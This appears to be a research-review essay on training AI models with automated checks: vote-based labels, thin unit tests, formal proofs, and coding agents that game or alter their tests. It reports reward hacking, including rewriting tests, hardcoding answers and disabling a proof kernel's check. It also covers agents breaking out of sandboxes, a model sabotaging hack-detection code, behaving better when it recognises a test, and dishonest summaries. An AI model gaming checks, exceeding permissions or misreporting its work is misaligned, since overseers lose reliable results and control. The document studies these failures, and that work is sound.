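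Taking more votes does not help if the model usually makes the same mistake. With two possible answers and 101 votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in general that a larger vote makes the majority more stable but cannot correct it. In Campbell's terms, the world influences the selection only through what the model has already learned.

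The vote also changes as the policy changes. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, while its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. Those are the scores of a model that always solves five of the problems and never solves the other 25. On problems where the majority answer was wrong, the model no longer gave any correct answers that could have outvoted it.

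Zhou and colleagues describe this as selection without enough variation. Their method still rewards every majority answer more than any minority answer, but within each group it gives a higher reward to answers whose reasoning differs from the rest. It also adds a bonus for varied output and loosens the limit on increases in probability. On the 2025 AIME, which the model had not trained on, this method scored 17.1% on pass@1 and 42.0% on pass@16. Training on the majority vote alone gave 4.6% and 18.5%, both lower than the model's scores before training.

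Long runs can collapse, depending partly on how many problems they train on. A theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain this, because it predicts only that the policy becomes more certain of its first majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a weight change in a direction shared by many problems, much as a wrong answer spreads when it is accepted on many prompts. Removing that shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it made the collapse recur. The paper's theory could rank runs by risk before training, but it predicted which ones would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse.

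## Code and formal proof: how much of the specification is checked

Majority voting doesn't check an answer against the problem. Unit tests do, but only for a handful of inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input. Both tests and proofs depend on a specification of what the program or theorem is supposed to establish, and people can leave something out of it.

This Python function should report whether a year is a leap year:

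```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function returns True whenever the year is divisible by 4, and it is tested on 2023, 2024 and 2000. It passes all three tests but is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Only three years in every 400 expose the mistake, so a test on a random year has a 0.75% chance of catching it, and a hundred such tests have a 53% chance. A programmer who knows the rule can catch it with a single test on 1900.

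To prove a leap-year function correct, someone must first state the rule: a leap year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or it is divisible by 400. A function that tests only for divisibility by 4 breaks that rule, so a proof checker will reject every proof that it is correct. But if the person writing the rule also forgets about century years and asks only for divisibility by 4, the checker will accept a valid proof even though the function is wrong for 1900.

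### Training on thin tests

MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang used the two sets to measure how having few tests per task affects training. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, so the result does not come from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

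Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. In five runs, programs earned reward by passing the original tests, and in five otherwise identical runs, they had to pass the extra tests instead. Zhang then scored all the models with extra tests on 292 tasks not used in training.

The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as harmless, and the interval excludes a gap that large. That threshold was fairly lenient, though, because both sets of models improved by only about 2 points in training. Even a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

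#### What the reward paid for

During training, about 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Not all of these failures were hacks, because the extra tests were generated automatically and contained mistakes too. Zhang classified all 2,821 failing programs under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. In most of the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used an input that the task ruled out, assumed a different convention or ran out of time. So roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong.

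The 47.57% estimate is uncertain because the errors cluster in a few tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. Zhang also had not planned this analysis in advance, and the estimate fell from an initial 68.84% as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. In two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

Accepted errors made up about the same share of the rewarded programs at the end of training as in the first steps. The share still did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps with the two other models, although for one of them the experiment would probably not have detected a rise of four percentage points.

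Zhang also sampled the base models on tasks where training kept rewarding a characteristic wrong output. On 9 of 11 such tasks, that output was at least as common among the base models' accepted errors as among the trained models' (7 of 11 when Zhang pooled the models instead of averaging them). The programs looked like honest attempts. On the task that produced the largest number of truly wrong programs, all 55 were different, and a search for the usual signs of cheating found none. Zhang concludes that the thin tests accepted mistakes the models already made and did not cause new ones.

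This happened even though training reinforced only suspect code in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program. In those groups, every accepted program failed the extra tests.

A developer can find the weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and recorded how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The result predicted which tasks would later reward suspect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the suspect programs.

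Zhang tested small models on short exercises and does not extend the result to larger models. There may still be some damage where the tests are weakest. On the held-out tasks with known gaps in their tests, the models trained on extra tests scored 1.6 points higher, but the difference was reversed in one of the other two models.

### Cheating that training amplifies

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where the model can cheat on every task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 27 from 2, 3 and 7 with (2 + 7) × 3. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or making the test always return True. A separate program checks the arithmetic, so the team knew exactly how often each model cheated.

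Of eight models trained directly this way, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned them just as much reward.

The team then added a common preliminary step, training the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this step, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised the rate in several of them, and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually cheated on 96% of test puzzles. For some models, this was reward hacking in the strict sense, because they stopped producing correct solutions that they had been producing before.

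When the team deleted the cheating solutions before the imitation step and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is the best evidence that those examples caused the cheating. They also seem to have affected how the model cheated. When trained on them, it almost always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating by itself always changed the target to a number it could reach.

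The behavior carried over to HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. The models could see up to three of the tests, and a language model judged whether each passing program had just hardcoded the expected answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share judged to have done this rose from 3% to 38%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge moderately well, so the exact figures are rough, but the increase is large. Llama 3.1 8B was given the same examples and did not learn to cheat.

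EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trouble producing hacking. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose verifiers contain 26 kinds of deliberate flaw, and a secure verifier that measures the true result. The team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were buggy programs that had passed incomplete tests, like the ones in Zhang's experiment.

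EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. Training can only reinforce exploits that a model actually tries, so a base model's ability to find exploits may be a poor guide to what training will reinforce.

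### Fixing real software

Tests for real software cover less of what matters than tests for a ten-line exercise, because the program is larger and users want more from it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. A model submits changes to the code and passes if the project's tests pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the problem. Each model saw the problem, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the start of the reference fix, which the project had adopted. Rajan ran every passing patch and counted a task as hackable if a patch behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. One patch skipped the faulty code only when one of the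 two test functions was running.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. Rajan's first version gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, which other papers, including Arunkumar et al., cite as 28.5%. Rajan later found that the supposed exploits on three of the tasks were the correct fix.

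Such attacks show what the tests permit. Rajan examined what the tests accept in ordinary use, looking at successful attempts used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Among 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference fix, a language model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. Most of these were not deliberate attacks, but one detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the newer DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong.

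Other audits of DeepSWE report results that look much worse, but they measure different things. *TestJack* (2026) refuted 43.5% of passing attempts by writing extra tests that the reference fix passes. *Veritas* (2026) found that on 36 of 106 tasks, the official checks gave full marks to the reference fix with one piece removed. Rajan counted only cases with a difference on a stated requirement and agreement among several model reviews, so 12 is a lower bound. A test that the reference passes can still require behavior that the instructions never mentioned, and *TestJack* attributes much of the disagreement between its own two methods to underspecified instructions. The number of accepted patches that count as errors therefore depends on how much of the specification a programmer should have inferred.

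#### Tests that demand too much

Tests can also check for details that the task does not require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection similar to SWE-bench. On 1,091 of them, the tests rejected a patch that followed the instructions but did not match a detail of the reference fix. A policy trained on such tasks earns reward for guessing the original programmer's choices.

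Adding tests can cause more correct fixes to be rejected. In Rajan's study, a language model wrote tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that ran properly also rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches these mistakes, but it doesn't catch tests that accept the reference fix and reject other valid ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference fix.

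### What a maintainer would merge

Software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, judge patches on more than whether they pass the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

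Lu, Pan and colleagues turned this standard into a benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) by asking whether a maintainer would merge the change. For the second version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

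Some criteria cover unstated requirements. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough programmer fixes both. A test written for the reported case would pass even if the second bug remained.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
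| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The models in the table are within about 10 points of each other on the earlier version and 28 points apart on the new one. The stricter criteria may have widened the gap, but Cognition also made the tasks larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unstated requirements. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score since then, 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

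### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof in Lean is code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so even if a policy guesses at random until the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms.

A reader who trusts the kernel and the axioms can therefore skip the proof but still has to read the statement and its definitions. For some theorems, this saves a lot of reading. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few mathematicians can follow the whole proof, but the statement is easy to read: no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

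Other statements are easier to get wrong. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. For example, a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd is easy to prove but applies to no number.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In an attack on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan found a solution that passed by defining its own proof command and using it to switch off the kernel's check. The kernel never examined the proof, so the attack didn't need a kernel bug. Running the kernel separately on the finished proof would catch this exploit.

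#### Training on checked proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had accepted (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and training made the successful steps more likely. It then solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had translated into Lean by hand.

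A mistranslated problem does less harm in training AlphaProof than a weak test does in training a model to code. If the translation drops a condition, the formal statement may become false or trivial, but AlphaProof still earns reward only for a valid proof or disproof of it. It then trains on an unintended problem, but the reward doesn't reinforce an invalid argument.

That protection disappears if one model writes the statement, proves it, and earns reward whenever the proof passes. It can then earn more by choosing statements that are easy to prove. For the leap-year function, it could write the specification "divisible by 4" and prove that the program meets it. A developer can prevent this by setting the statement in advance or by having someone else check the translation.

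#### Proofs of the wrong statement

In late 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, an open problem posed by Paul Erdős (number 124 in an online collection). Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. The version without the condition follows from a known result, although nobody had noticed. Aristotle was given this version and proved it, but it is easier than the problem Erdős seems to have intended.

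Here the mistake was Erdős's own, and it survived in print for decades. Translating a problem into Lean can introduce more errors. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of the problems in a widely used benchmark and found discrepancies in more than half. They also tested systems that had to translate each problem and then prove it. Based on published success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, these systems would be expected to translate and prove about 67% of problems correctly, but the best combination managed about 36%.

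### Selection without training

A loose check can mislead a search even when no model is trained on its results. In AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further proposals. The language model's weights never change, so variation and selection act on a store of programs rather than on the model.

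In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched or improved on the best known constructions for many of them, but it also found faults in the evaluators. Tao, a co-author, describes a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny numerical error, and AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by placing many of the corners at almost the same point.

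The trick works because if four corners lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a billionth. An evaluator that ignores differences that small treats the distances as equal. Exact arithmetic can detect the differences, and so can interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in each calculation. Tao notes that designing evaluators that AlphaEvolve could not exploit took considerable human effort.

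After fixing the evaluator, the team can discard the bad constructions and rerun the search with the same language model. In training, developers can restart cleanly only from an earlier copy of the weights, because a policy that has learned a trick may also use it on other tasks, as the Countdown models did on HumanEval.

### Machine-checked results in 2026

Exact checks have now confirmed results far harder than competition problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one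 sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

A long argument in these fields can contain a mistake that experts overlook for years. A machine-checked proof removes that worry for the formal statement, however the model that wrote it was trained. It does not show that the model is reliable when nothing checks its answer.

The Yang–Mills statement needs more human judgement than Fermat's, because someone must first define what it means for such a theory to exist. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee also thought OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, and proof checkers do not examine attribution.

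How much of a program's specification a formal proof checks usually depends on which properties someone chose to prove. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no collection of tests could establish. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and it does not show that the programs compute the right answers.

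*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies formal proofs to the kind of code repair that SWE-bench tests. A specification states what must be true before and after a function runs, and a checker verifies that the repaired function meets it. The project built working specifications and proofs for 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. For 22 of the other 24, the correct patch changed nothing that such a specification can describe. In some evaluations, the verified program was separate from the patch the model submitted, so a judge had to confirm that the two agreed.

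## Agents that can change or exploit their test environment

A coding agent can often edit the tests that score it, because it works on the same computer as the tests and has permission to read and change files, whereas a model that answers a mathematics problem cannot edit the answer key. An agent can therefore sometimes alter its verifier in a way that an animal cannot alter its senses. An animal that relies on vision, one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, may walk into glass, but it cannot rewrite its visual system to stop seeing the glass.

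### Weak checks, leaked answers and altered checks

Suppose an agent has to write the median function, and the folder it works in also contains the four tests. The agent can earn reward in three ways without solving the task, and each needs a different fix.

| Fault | What the agent does | What the reward still depends on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check | Returns a middle entry for every list | The true medians of four odd-length lists | Add a list of even length |
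| Leaked answer | Copies the expected results from the test file | The work of whoever calculated those results | Hide the results |
| Alterable check | Rewrites the tests so that any function passes | Nothing about medians | Score with a copy of the tests that the agent cannot reach |

An agent that copies leaked answers tracks the contents of the answer file, so its output would change if someone changed the results there. But it tracks medians only while the file is there and correct, much as the broken calculator tracked primes only with the demon's help. Once an agent can alter the check, the true medians no longer influence which responses training keeps.

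Training reinforces such tricks most strongly when honest attempts fail. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a task rewrites the tests and passes. If the other 15 fail, the average reward is 1/16 and the trick has an advantage of 15/16, or about 0.94. If 12 of the other 15 pass honestly, its advantage is only 3/16, or about 0.19. If an impossible task slips into the training set, only cheating can earn a reward on it.

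### What METR found in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents all this in leading models, mostly OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that looked up the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the scorer's timing. On a programming contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

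An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks the model eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, but those tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

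The true rates may be considerably higher. METR looked for hacks by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model flag suspicious runs. When it used both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found two hacks with both, two more only with the flagging model, and one only by inspecting high scores.

o3 was not trained on METR's scores, so it gained nothing by cheating on METR's tasks. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, on tasks that were probably similar. People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one case where a person cheated as the models did.

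### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

METR had to judge case by case whether a high score came from a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by building tasks on which every pass is a hack. They had a language model alter the unit tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. In "one-off" tasks, a single expected result is wrong. In "conflicting" tasks, the tests specify two different results for the same input.

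Each kind has 349 tasks made from SWE-bench Verified and 103 made from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. In the main prompts, the agent was told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the instructions and tests disagreed, so the ideal score is 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models also wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave different results on repeated calls, or made every comparison succeed.

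Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because hard tasks take longer to understand, even for an agent that is only trying to pass. The finding doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, which concerns the habits that training strengthens, because these models were already trained.

The experiments also varied agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored those scores and prevented the cheating method Opus 4.1 used most. Agents could still tailor code to a particular test, because they could see its expected result.

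Giving models the option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Opus 4.1. The option had a fairly small downside on ordinary tasks.

### Hacking rates in 2026

Developers now publish similar measurements in system cards, their reports on a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning effort. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives comparable figures, as does Digital Applied (2026), which covers the June card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

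| Task | What counts as a failure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Hacking | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Hacking | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Hacking | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
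| Summarising a coding session that failed | A dishonest summary | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Office work that meets a warning or access error | Working around it | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut | A substantial attack on the shortcut | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The last row covers a leaked answer that takes effort to reach. In these exercises the agent must break into an assigned target to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI placed a second string in neighbouring infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. It built the test after an incident in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers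 to a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra did not use the shortcut and solved 1.3% of the exercises properly. OpenAI had penalised cheating during Astra's training, but not in environments built to resemble this one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions tests on impossible tasks and says the model, released in September, is much less likely than recent ones to exceed its boundaries, but it gives no hacking rate. In December the safety company Gray Swan published hacking rates from its own tests, which covered 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA also reports 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

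Gray Swan's definition is broad. One of its examples is an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was still using, which is careless or worse but does not involve fooling a scorer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different set of environments, in which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Because definitions and environments differ, a model's hacking rate means little unless it is reported with the test that produced it.

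Rates have mostly fallen at OpenAI and Anthropic, though not with every release. On the summarising test, Digital Applied reports 3.7% for Opus 4.8 but 6.0% for the newer Mythos 5. Subtracting a 2026 figure from GPT-5's 76% would not measure the fall, because the tasks differ. The Gray Swan results show that rates have not fallen at every developer.

#### Whether the models behave well only when tested

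A lower cheating rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in one environment, but adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for Sol. Flagged cases of serious misbehaviour fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, though searches for login credentials became more common. The fall was about as large after OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed awareness of being evaluated, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model may notice a test without writing that down, and OpenAI also found that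 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source projects. Everything in these runs was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

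### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

METR worried in 2025 that rewarding hacks in training might also teach a model to scheme. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested something close to this at Anthropic:

1. They took a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described them or by putting the information in the prompt.
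2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because a model could cheat in them.
3. They measured how it behaved in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at about the same time, although nobody had trained it to do this. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. About half its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. When the team asked it to work on the project's own code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

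Ordinary safety training on prompts that looked like chat conversations made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

Three remedies worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was safety training on more varied situations, including agentic ones. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With this method, the model still cheated in nearly all its attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

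The team's explanation is that in text written by people, cheating is associated with other bad conduct, so a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like a character who does both. If the prompt permits the hack, the same action no longer fits that character, which is why the prompt matters so much even when the rewarded behaviour is identical. Inoculation doesn't improve the code, though, so a developer who wants working programs still has to fix the tests.

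#### How realistic the experiment was

One objection is that MacDiarmid and colleagues planted the knowledge of how to cheat and picked environments where cheating was possible. This help seems to have mattered, because EleutherAI struggled to get Qwen3 models to hack without telling them to look for exploits. The hacks were also blatant, and a developer would probably notice if a production model cheated almost every time. The team did not claim that Anthropic's released models had become misaligned in this way.

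However, the environments were real, and descriptions of test-cheating are now common in public training text, so a pretrained model in 2026 may not need synthetic documents. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training again moved on to more serious misbehaviour. The earlier experiment is good evidence that cheating can lead to such misbehaviour, but weak evidence of how often it does. The hacked share also matters more than the lost accuracy suggests, because a few rewarded hacks could affect behaviour on tasks without a checker.

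### False beliefs and misdirected aims

Plantinga's Paul escaped the tiger because a false belief and an odd desire happened to produce the right action. An agent that games its tests may instead have accurate beliefs and the wrong aim. An agent's "aim" here means only the outcome it keeps bringing about when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like a human intention.

Gaming a test often requires knowing a good deal. An agent that passes contradictory tests by returning different results for the same input has to notice that the tests conflict. If an agent writes a primality check that is correct except for a special case for 7, the exception probably doesn't reflect a sincere belief that 7 is not prime, since the code handles every other number correctly. In such cases the agent seems to track the facts about both the task and the checker, but it uses them to pass the tests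 without doing the task properly.

The model might still misunderstand what the user wants. METR tested this by asking o3, after it had planned the hack on the graphics task, whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its hacks did fit the intention, so it was not simply following a leading question. But this shows only that the model can recognise the conflict when asked, and it may not have considered it while working.

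A better test is to clear up any misunderstanding beforehand and see whether the hacking stops. The results differ between models:

- On another RE-Bench task, METR told o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat. This made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most of its 20 attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences.
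- On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt had told it to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some of that 92% may have been a reasonable guess about which instruction mattered more.
- In the UK institute's exercises, explicitly excluding the internet reduced Astra's attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%.

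Ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't explain o3's behaviour well. GPT-5 and Astra may not have known what the user would want, or they may have known and treated it as optional until someone stated it explicitly. Astra's reasoning somewhat supports the second explanation. In a set of runs selected as likely to go out of bounds, it considered the limits of the exercise every time and often exceeded them anyway. But if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

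Some failures involve false beliefs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Even an agent with good aims could do harm after receiving this false description. Better information about the environment would address this kind of failure, but an agent that already knows it is cheating can use better information to cheat more effectively.

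The two can also occur together. In a METR task about programming contests, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could access and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, though it admits that trying to read nonexistent answers is not clearly cheating.

For a user, an agent's report matters more than what the agent knows, and the report can be inaccurate even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. While checking runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did. Automated monitors also miss cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude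 models look for cheating in records of the impossible tasks, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects. In one case the monitors missed, Opus 4.1 had justified obeying a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

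## Guessing and confidence when answers are scored right or wrong

Training on a verifier's verdicts can teach a model to guess, even if the verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, and no agent can tamper with it. Tracking the truth includes recognising when one doesn't know, but a verifier that rewards only right answers gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, the same as a wrong invented answer.

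### When it pays to answer

Let a right answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than 0 when

p > L/(1 + L).

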